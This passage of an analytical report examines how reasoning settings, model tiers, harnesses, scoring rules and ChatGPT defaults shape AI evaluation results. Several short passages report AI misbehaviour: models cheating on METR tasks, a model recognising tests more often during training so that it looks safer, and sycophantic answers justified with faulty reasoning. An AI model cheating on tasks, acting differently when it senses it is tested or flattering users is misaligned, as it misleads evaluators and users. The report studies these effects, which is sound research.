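| Causal errors (*HalluWorld*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1% | 25.2% |

A model can also lower its error rate by declining to answer. When reasoning was turned on, the share of obscure questions that Claude Sonnet 4 declined rose from 7.7% to 14.7%, and its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 71.8% to 68.6%. When GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share it declined fell from 32.7% to 9.0%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 7.1% to 26.3%. There were only 39 questions, each asked four times, so the differences for Sonnet 4 are uncertain, but the change in GPT-5-mini is too large to dismiss.

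*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that, with reasoning on, Qwen3 models also gave more definite judgements when asked to find false claims in a text. In that case, they found more of the false claims too.

The difference in accuracy between an old and a new product can be much larger than the effect of reasoning alone. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not give the underlying error rates. The models, their tuning and their use of sources all differ, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

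At least one failure remained whether reasoning was on or off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models trust a source less when its statistics are impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B barely did. In both modes, the study's trust score for sources with impossible numbers stayed within 0.03 of the score for those with valid ones. The models responded to how methodical the source sounded. A test with reasoning off would have been enough to find this weakness in all four.

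### Sycophancy and persuasion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared answers given with and without reasoning, on factual questions and matters of opinion. Reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in the final answer, but sometimes the model still agreed with the user and justified that view in its reasoning with calculation errors, faulty logic or one-sided arguments.

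A test that counts only final answers would record the overall improvement and miss this change. A user may question a bare wrong answer, but may be harder to correct if the answer comes with a page of plausible working. Tests of a non-reasoning model are therefore likely to overstate how often a reasoning model gives in, and they can't show how convincing it is when it does.

Longer reasoning does not reliably mean less sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and found only a weak link between the length of a reasoning trace and sycophancy, positive for some models and negative for others. This doesn't contradict the finding of Feng and colleagues, who compared reasoning with direct answers rather than longer traces with shorter ones.

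*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that reasoning made models more persuasive and harder to persuade. When a reasoning model's thinking content was added, its success rate at changing another model's answer rose by 21 points on average. On factual questions, reasoning made models up to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong answer from another model.

Much of the gain in persuasion seems to have come from length, since meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work as well as coherent reasoning. The targets were language models, and people might not be swayed by padding in the same way. Users of products that hide the reasoning trace would not see the extra text. These results are weak evidence that reasoning models persuade people better, and stronger evidence about systems in which several models exchange arguments.

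### When the test changes the result

In all of these comparisons, the measure has to mean the same thing for both models or settings. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) shows how two measures of one model can lead to different conclusions about the effect of reasoning. QwQ-32B detected harmful text with about 80% accuracy whether reasoning was on or off. But a moderation service may need a strict threshold that flags only 1% of harmless texts. At that threshold, the model caught 31.7% of harmful texts with reasoning off and only 8.1% with it on.

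Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

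A weaker stand-in might rarely find a way to cheat, so its time horizon would be about the same under either rule. The measured gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol would then depend mostly on the rule. If the two models cheat at different rates, an evaluator has to report the result under both rules.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported results from one experimental training run it worked on with OpenAI. The model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. The model was not a released product, and other training may have a different effect.

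Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, so the model looks safer although its behaviour outside tests has not changed. Test results may therefore reflect ordinary behaviour more accurately for a stand-in that seldom recognises tests than for the target model.

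The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

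If a cheaper model scored 30% with the standard harness, it would be 32.7 points behind Astra's 62.7% on the same harness and 69.9 points behind Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's software. The second gap combines the difference between the models with the difference between the harnesses. The 99.9% is still useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's software, but the 62.7% is the right score to compare with the cheaper model's.

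## Whether the gap is narrowing or widening

The models that researchers study could be falling further behind the strongest ones available, whether the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning settings is growing or shrinking within each generation of models. For example, if researchers keep testing GPT-4o while companies release better models, published results will describe current models less and less well, even if every new model performs the same with reasoning on or off.

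### How far published studies are behind the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They used a DeepSeek language model to extract the details from the papers and checked a sample of its output themselves.

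A paper's gap is the difference in Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score between the best model available on the test date and the strongest model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9.

The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), and it grew in every field the audit covered. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models researchers tested improved about two thirds as fast. In papers from early 2026, the most common model was still GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

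The gap was much larger in the 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older, with a median of 29.35 points. Many of these papers named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor assumed meant GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the model from the date, the median gap for the whole set of papers fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

### Time, tier and unreported settings

The 10.45 points cover only two of the audit's three components, an older model and a cheaper tier, and leave out unreported settings. A study that tests the best available model with reasoning switched off has an ECI gap of zero, even if its results are far from what the model achieves with reasoning on.

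For tier, Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that tested a model when a stronger sibling was available, with a median difference of 12.63 points. This figure depends heavily on how the audit selected, dated and scored models. It included a paper only if the sibling scored higher, so the difference could not be zero or negative. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the data dates exactly 90 days apart, the maximum the audit allows. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date puts the pair over the limit and lowers the median to 8.54. On a different capability index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero.

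The audit found that only 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models gave the reasoning setting, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any. Just 1.18% gave every setting that applied, although this share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. When a paper omits the reasoning setting, readers comparing its result with a current reasoning model do not know which gap to allow for.

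### How much depends on the test date

Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. This assumption has a large effect on the gap, because an earlier test date means comparing against a weaker frontier. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 points if they assume a delay of a year.

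The 746 papers that reported when they ran their tests and used a model with an ECI score had a median gap of 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. These papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers reported a date but only 5% of programming papers did. However, this is the only estimate that doesn't use guessed dates. The median study probably tested a model that was behind the frontier at the time, but the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. The evidence that the gap is growing is stronger, because the growth stayed positive under every assumption about dates and on two other capability scales.

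Readers usually want to know about the models available when they read a paper. The average model in newly published papers was 7.64 points behind that month's frontier in April 2023 and 22.46 points behind in April 2026. Even a study that used the best model available at the time can therefore be well out of date when someone cites it.

None of these figures shows that a paper's conclusion is wrong; as Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The ECI gap is a difference in general capability, while D is the difference on whatever the paper measured. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 differ greatly in capability, but neither showed a clear drop in accuracy when researchers repeated Apple's test of irrelevant details in maths problems. But on OpenAI's test of factual errors, results differed greatly between models one generation apart.

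The audit does not support the idea that papers with negative findings about AI tend to rely on weaker models. After adjusting for field, year and journal, papers with negative conclusions had a gap 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive ones, and the confidence interval included zero. Because the audit compared different papers on different tasks, it can't show what would happen if researchers repeated a negative study on a stronger model.

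Authors are also making broader claims while the models they test fall further behind the frontier. The odds that an abstract's conclusion is about "AI" or language models in general rose by about 23% a year.

### The age of models in medical research

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the age of models, not their capability. It covered 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, a database of medical research. About half named a model in the title or abstract whose release the researchers could date. For these, the paper measured the lag between the release of the newest named model and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

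Part of this rise is automatic, because a model with no new releases becomes one quarter older every quarter. Suppose half of all studies use a discontinued model, half use a model family that its developer keeps updating, and both are one quarter old. Eight quarters later, the discontinued model is nine quarters old and the other family is still at one. If the shares stay the same, the mean lag rises from one quarter to five. If the discontinued model's share falls to 25%, the mean lag rises only to three quarters, so the move to newer models has offset half of the automatic increase.

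Bin Tareaf and colleagues made the same calculation with the real data. With the mix of model families fixed at its 2023 shares, the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92. It actually grew by 0.329 per quarter. The share offset is therefore

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%,

with a confidence interval of 50% to 65%. Medical researchers are adopting newer models, but at little more than half the rate needed to stop the lag from growing. The lag also grew, more slowly, among studies of families that still had releases in 2024 or later, so old ChatGPT studies don't account for all of it.

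Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial used a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this difference comes from which models the trials use, rather than from the year or two that trials take. Of the trials that named a model, 62.1% tested a discontinued model family, compared with 15.6% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were only 0.02 quarters behind other designs, though there were just 22 such trials.

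That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the method dates a study by the latest release in the named model family at the time of publication. If a trial used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and took 18 months to appear, the method would give it the date of a later GPT-4 release. The length of the trial then has almost no effect on the measured lag. Duration can also determine whether a model counts as discontinued. If a team planned a trial around ChatGPT in early 2023, when it was a current product, the developer may have retired the underlying model before the results came out. The data show that old model families account for most of the difference, but they don't rule out that faster trials would help. Treating the model as a replaceable part of the trial, as the researchers suggest, would help in either case.

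### Reasoning on and off over time

No published series appears to track the gap between scores with reasoning on and off across generations of models. Such a series would need several hybrid models, each tested in both settings on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* tracks progress over time, but it shows only the highest-scoring effort setting for each model.

The scores for individual models below come from versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. AIGazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading* and lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) republish Artificial Analysis's scores. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash come from a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

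| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 (no reasoning) | 73 (xhigh) | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67 (medium) | 73 (xhigh) | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 (no reasoning) | 64 (reasoning) | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 (no reasoning) | 71 (reasoning) | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 (low) | 73 (high) | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 (medium) | 60 (xhigh) | 3 |

Most of the gain comes from having any substantial reasoning. GPT-5.2 gained 19 points between no reasoning and medium effort, and only 6 more at the highest setting. A test at medium effort is therefore a much better stand-in for the highest setting than a test with reasoning off, at least on this index.

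The difference between medium and xhigh effort was 6 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that the gap is narrowing. The GPT-5.2 scores come from version 3.0 of the index and the GPT-5.5 scores from version 4.0, and the two versions used different tests. Such changes can affect scores a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists Grok 4.6 at 44 at high effort on an earlier version of the index, while its *Grok 4.6* page lists the model at 31 on the current version, even at a higher effort setting.

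Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, comes closest to showing a trend. It compares the progress of reasoning and non-reasoning models on individual benchmarks. On a mock version of the AIME maths competition, non-reasoning models improved slowly and reasoning models were far ahead. On GeoBench, in which models guess a photo's location, there was little difference. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain from reasoning. These comparisons include separately trained models and are more than a year old, so they don't show how the gap has changed in recent hybrid models.

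More recent comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off also vary by task. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, thinking mode raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 33.3 points on questions about social intent but lowered it in several other categories. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found almost no difference between modes for Gemma4-31B on tasks involving individual characters, which it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognising palindromes with thinking on.

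A gap also shrinks when both settings approach a perfect score. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B's exact-match score rose from 96.1% without thinking to 97.6% with it, when the largest possible gain was 3.9 points. If the gap on an old benchmark shrinks over several years, the benchmark may have become too easy, and the gap on harder problems could be growing.

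### Reasons the gap might narrow

Companies increasingly use a single model for quick answers and long reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would handle both for Plus and Pro subscribers, who set the amount of reasoning with a slider. OpenAI said it wanted moving to higher effort not to feel like switching to another model. The original GPT-5 router could send two messages in the same conversation to different models.

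Some evidence suggests that sharing weights makes behaviour more similar. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored conversations for a quality it calls "warm restraint". None of the eleven models whose reasoning could be switched on and off scored significantly lower with it on. The average change was +0.17 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Large drops, of 1.9 to 2.7 points, appeared only in comparisons of separately trained chat and reasoning models. But shared weights do not guarantee the same behaviour on every measure. Switching on reasoning raised the rate of unsafe responses in the smaller Qwen3 models by several points.

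Developers also put reasoning data into training that affects both settings. The Olmo 3 team included reasoning traces in midtraining and started its instruct model from a reasoning checkpoint. Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of the benefit remains when a model does not think for longer. It fitted a curve that predicts benchmark scores from pretraining compute. It used the curve to find how much pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model, then divided that by the amount the non-reasoning model had received.

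The result was a gain of about 10 times on three maths and science benchmarks, with wide uncertainty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. If their effects multiply to give a total gain of 10 times, each contributes a factor of about 3.2, and the model keeps the gain from reasoning training when reasoning is off. This estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training.

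Hybrid models can also still do some reasoning with thinking switched off, as Qwen3-8B did on maths problems. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that the newer Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 1,664 tokens per problem on the MATH-500 benchmark with thinking off, and 8,003 with it on.

Distillation can narrow the gap between separate models too. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3, its non-reasoning model, from an early version of R1. So when the Apple team compared R1 with V3 on puzzles, both models had learned from a reasoning model. Distillation probably makes V3 a closer stand-in for R1 than an older chat model would be, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it removed.

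A narrower gap isn't always a sign of progress, because it can also result from a worse reasoning mode. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to improve Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, tested on the AIME 2024 maths competition:

| Qwen3-14B | Direct answer | Thinking on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 45.8% | 35.8 points |
| After training | 26.7% | 22.2% | −4.5 points |

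The gap almost disappeared, but mainly because the model's accuracy with thinking on fell by more than half. The researchers at first counted the training as a success because they had tested only direct answers, which had improved by 16.7 points. They later attributed most of that improvement to how the test extracted answers, not to better reasoning. Although the gap after training was small, the direct-answer test showed a gain from training that had reduced accuracy with thinking on.

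### Reasons the gap might widen

Companies are putting more effort into post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less total compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and focused on scaling up post-training of a smaller model. This makes pretrained base models worse stand-ins, because more of the finished model's abilities may come from training they have not had. The effect on hybrid models is less clear. Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces probably helps most when the model writes a trace, but it also changes the weights that produce direct answers. If Epoch's estimate for Claude is right, about half of the benefit carries over to answers without extended thinking.

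Longer tasks provide a stronger reason to expect a wider gap, because errors accumulate as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time with reasoning off and 99% of the time with it on, it completes the whole task at these rates:

| Steps in the task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 8.7 points |
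| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 points |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 23.3 points |
| 300 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.7 points |

The gap grows from 1 point to about 24 as tasks get longer, then shrinks on very long tasks, where both settings nearly always fail. It can therefore widen as people give models longer jobs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index no longer includes general knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, and much of it now covers coding and extended work tasks. This change alone could also widen the measured gap.

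*Reasoning Shift*, by contrast, found that a long input shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 53% and its non-thinking answers by 19%. If models also reason less during long tasks, where the context fills up with files and earlier steps, reasoning may help less per step than it does on short problems.

Tools and scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task of many steps, can add to the difference. Gringras and Salahshoor give a worked example using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% with thinking on and estimate how much would remain after nine downgrades. Worse scaffolding keeps 53% of the score, removing tools keeps 69%, and downgrading reasoning keeps 90%. All nine together leave a score of 9.9%. They estimated six of the factors from other public comparisons, and multiplying all nine assumes they are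 independent. The factors for scaffolding, tools and reasoning each include a change of model, so the example can't show which matters most. It does show how a study that omits several of them at once could report scores far below those of the strongest setup.

Providers have also added higher effort settings. If scores improve at the top setting but not at the bottom one, the full range widens, but so far the gains near the top look small compared with the extra tokens used. In the benchmark runs for the index, Gemini 3 Flash scored 16 points higher with reasoning than without, but used about 22 times as many tokens (160 million versus 7.4 million).

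Some providers are removing the option to turn reasoning off. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 (Low)* lists a non-reasoning version of that model, but the company's page for Grok 4.6 lists only four levels of reasoning, from low to xhigh. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five model families. It had to use Gemini 3 Flash for Google because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does not accept any setting below "low". Even Flash's "minimal" setting involves a little reasoning, so the paper treats that comparison as minimal against low thinking. Outsiders therefore can't measure the gap between reasoning on and off for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, just as they can't for GPT-6 Astra.

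## Which models people actually reach

Testing a model with reasoning off matters less if hardly anyone uses it that way. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 7% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model each day. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, tokens and people, in different groups of users.

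### Counting people, messages, tokens and high-stakes conversations

A configuration's *exposure* is how much use it gets, which can be counted in people, messages, tokens or high-stakes conversations (those in which a bad answer could do serious harm).

Suppose that 900 people each send a chatbot 5 messages in a day, all with reasoning off. Another 100 people send 20 messages each and turn reasoning on for half of them. Each message and its answer take 500 tokens without reasoning and 10,000 with it. Of the day's messages, 100 are about urgent medical symptoms, and 5 of those have reasoning on. With these invented numbers, the share of use that involves reasoning depends heavily on the unit:

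| Unit | Total | With reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (at least one message with reasoning) | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Messages | 6,500 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Tokens | 12.75 million | 10 million | 78% |
| Messages about urgent symptoms | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The share of people shows what a typical user gets, and the share of messages shows how many answers a known fault could affect. The share of tokens is the closest measure of computing use. The share of high-stakes messages matters most for safety, but nobody can work it out from the other three, because the people with the most urgent questions may not be the heaviest users.

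Hybrid models also make the count ambiguous. Someone who sends one a quick question with reasoning off is using a model that can reason, but is not getting a reasoned answer. The count would include that person only if it went by model rather than by setting.

### ChatGPT before and after the router

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Altman as saying that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 with a router that could choose a reasoning model for the user. Before that, people had to pick one from a menu, and Willison points out that few did.

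Even after the rise, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day. If the same free users were active every day, anywhere from 7% (the same people each day) to 49% (different people each day) could have used one at least once a week. The share of free users' messages answered by a reasoning model could be well below 7%, since a user counts after just one such answer that day.

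In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that these users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. They could still select a reasoning model manually. According to an unnamed source, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The router also cost OpenAI money by sending more questions to expensive models. OpenAI said it made the change because free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

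If free users then chose reasoning as rarely as they had before the router, the share using it each day would have fallen back below 1%. Altman's figures predate the change, so they don't measure what happened after it.

### The defaults since then

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default model several times since the GPT-5 launch:

| From | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 with a router | GPT-5 with a router |
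| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Router kept |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol |

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) describes the May change to ChatGPT, which replaced one fast model with another. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, free users could not use its flagship, Sol, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

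In August, OpenAI gave free and Go users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and added a Think button for harder questions. The button gives Luna more time to answer but does not switch the user to Sol. Free users can get reasoning, but only from the smallest model in the family and only if they press the button. OpenAI said then that a billion people used ChatGPT every week, but its announcement had no forecast of how many would use the button.

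According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol was available on paid plans from 7 October and GPT-6 Luna on Free and Go from 8 October. In late November, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still named GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default. The release notes are probably right, because РБК-Україна's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*, a Ukrainian news report from the same week, also says that free users had GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator who relied only on the help page would have tested the previous generation.

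GPT-6.2 Sol began to replace GPT-6 Sol for paying users on 23 November, but OpenAI gave no date for Free and Go users. In OpenAI's internal tests in Chat, image understanding rose from 47.4% with GPT-6 to 71.7% with the new model, and success on especially difficult instructions rose from 62.5% to 78.1%. If those figures are accurate, the gap between the paid and free defaults probably grew that week, though the tests did not include Luna.

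Paying does not guarantee a reasoned answer either. Plus subscribers can choose Instant, Medium or High, and more expensive plans add Extra High and a Pro option. On Plus and Pro, Instant does not switch to a higher level automatically for complex questions, even if the user asks it to "think harder", according to an October version of *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

From December 2026, the Plus, Pro and Business plans have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The allowance is measured in tokens, and Instant chat does not count towards it, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. More advanced models and complex tasks generally use more of it. OpenAI had not disclosed how large the new limits would be when Keverenge (2026) wrote *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*.

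OpenAI expects that most subscribers won't run out of their allowance more often than before. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that some Plus users were already using theirs up quickly, but these are anecdotes. If subscribers save reasoning for their hardest questions to make their allowance last, its share of messages could fall even though every paid plan includes it.

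This history applies only to ChatGPT. Google, Anthropic and Meta choose their own defaults for Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and search companies choose the models behind their AI answers. Evaluators making claims about chatbot users in general have to check each product separately.

### The dispute over the free tier

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised the August change for limiting free users to OpenAI's weakest model. OpenAI replied that it was inaccurate to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience, and that Luna, though the smallest GPT-5.6 model, was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. The writer accepted that the free tier had improved, but maintained that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. He added that many people don't realise this because they assume ChatGPT is the same for everyone.

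OpenAI and The Decoder are each right about their own comparison. OpenAI compares Luna with the model free users had before, and The Decoder compares it with the model subscribers get on the same day.

OpenAI's test of factual errors gives a rough idea of the gap between Luna and Sol. Luna's error rate was about 38% of GPT-5.5 Instant's and Sol's was about 32%, so Luna made errors about 19% more often than Sol. On this test, moving from GPT-5.5 Instant, the old free default, to Luna reduced errors much more than moving from Luna to Sol.

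Nobody outside OpenAI has verified those results. The Decoder found the difference in quality obvious in its own testing but gives no scores. It also describes an earlier Instant model getting a data analysis completely wrong, while its larger reasoning counterpart did much better. The gap between tiers may well be larger on work like that than on factual questions.

### One name for several models

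The name of the default model is often not enough to reproduce it. ChatGPT has separate areas for Chat, for Work (longer tasks with files and connected apps) and for Codex. In August, OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in Chat, while Work and Codex kept the existing version under the same name.

OpenAI did this again in November, releasing GPT-6.2 Sol in Work, Codex and the API on the 17th and a version tuned for Chat six days later (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*).

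The evidence for GPT-6 is less direct. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Work and Codex in September, it called them "separate from the models available in Chat". But Chat did not have GPT-6 yet, so OpenAI may only have meant that Chat was still using GPT-5.6. In October, OpenAI brought models with the same two names to Chat and said those in Work and Codex were not changing.

Outside researchers usually test models through the API, so they may not be testing the version that Chat users get. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 on its index, but *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, says the score was for the API version at maximum effort. For Chat users, that score comes from a stand-in with the same name as the model they use.

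Labels such as "Instant" are even less specific, because OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind Instant can change as newer models roll out. The same model can also have different limits on different plans. According to OpenAI, in June 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant had a context window (the amount of text it can process at once) of 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. A 25,000-token medical record would fit in the context window on Plus but not on the free plan.

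Two people on the same plan may have different defaults. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to Work in October, it warned that some Plus and Pro users might see Terra at medium effort in the preset options where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

A usage limit can also change which model a subscriber gets. On the $200 Pro plan, a subscriber who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 at medium effort instead. OpenAI reportedly plans to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December, so this fallback will probably change.

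GPT-6 Pro, the strongest option in Chat, runs on GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers can choose the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in Work and Codex, but not in Chat. Even with the most expensive subscription, the doctor in the opening case would have to use Work, Codex or the API to reach GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why OpenRouter's majority is not a majority of people

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The records include the model and token count for each request, but not the text. Reasoning models' share of tokens rose from negligible at the start of 2025 to more than half by November.

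This share counts every token in a request to a reasoning model, including the user's text. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. The output includes any reasoning trace, so at most about 6% of all tokens (400 / 6,400) could have been reasoning. The measure also doesn't show whether a hybrid model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the most heavily used, had reasoning turned on. By the same measure, nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic might now count as reasoning, because Luna and Sol can both reason, even if most people never use more than Instant.

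Programming is much of the reason that token counts differ from counts of people. It grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% later in the year, and programming requests routinely have over 20,000 tokens of input. One developer whose coding agent makes 200 such requests in a day would use at least 4 million tokens, enough for 8,000 chat questions at 500 tokens each. A single large customer can also visibly shift the totals. In May 2025, one account caused most of a spike in the share of tokens from requests that used tools.

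OpenRouter's customers also choose a model for each request, or write software that does. Free ChatGPT users mostly get whatever OpenAI sets as the default. The under-1% figure from before ChatGPT's router suggests that few of them choose a reasoning model when they have to pick for themselves.

Aubakirova and colleagues claim that the median request to a language model is now part of an agent-like loop rather than a simple question, but their averages don't establish this. A minority of very long requests can raise an average without changing the median, and programming drove most of the growth in prompt length while other categories stayed fairly flat.

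The study is still useful for questions about coding agents and other software built on APIs. Some of that software serves the public, so it affects people other than developers. But the study's records can't show how many, and they end in November 2025.

### Who answers high-stakes questions

Free users also ask serious questions. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting free and Go users in the United States connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT and ask about their spending and investments. In the note announcing this, OpenAI did not name the model that answers.

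Conversations about mental health may reach a different model from other conversations. The GPT-5 router sent messages with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Free and Go users lost this routing when OpenAI removed the router. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the removal by saying GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

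In October 2026, OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT could still "switch automatically for safety" on the paid Plus and Pro plans, even with Instant selected. OpenAI had removed that sentence by late November, but the removal doesn't show whether the switching had stopped. If it continues, an evaluator who tests Instant through the API would measure the wrong model for conversations that trigger a safety switch.

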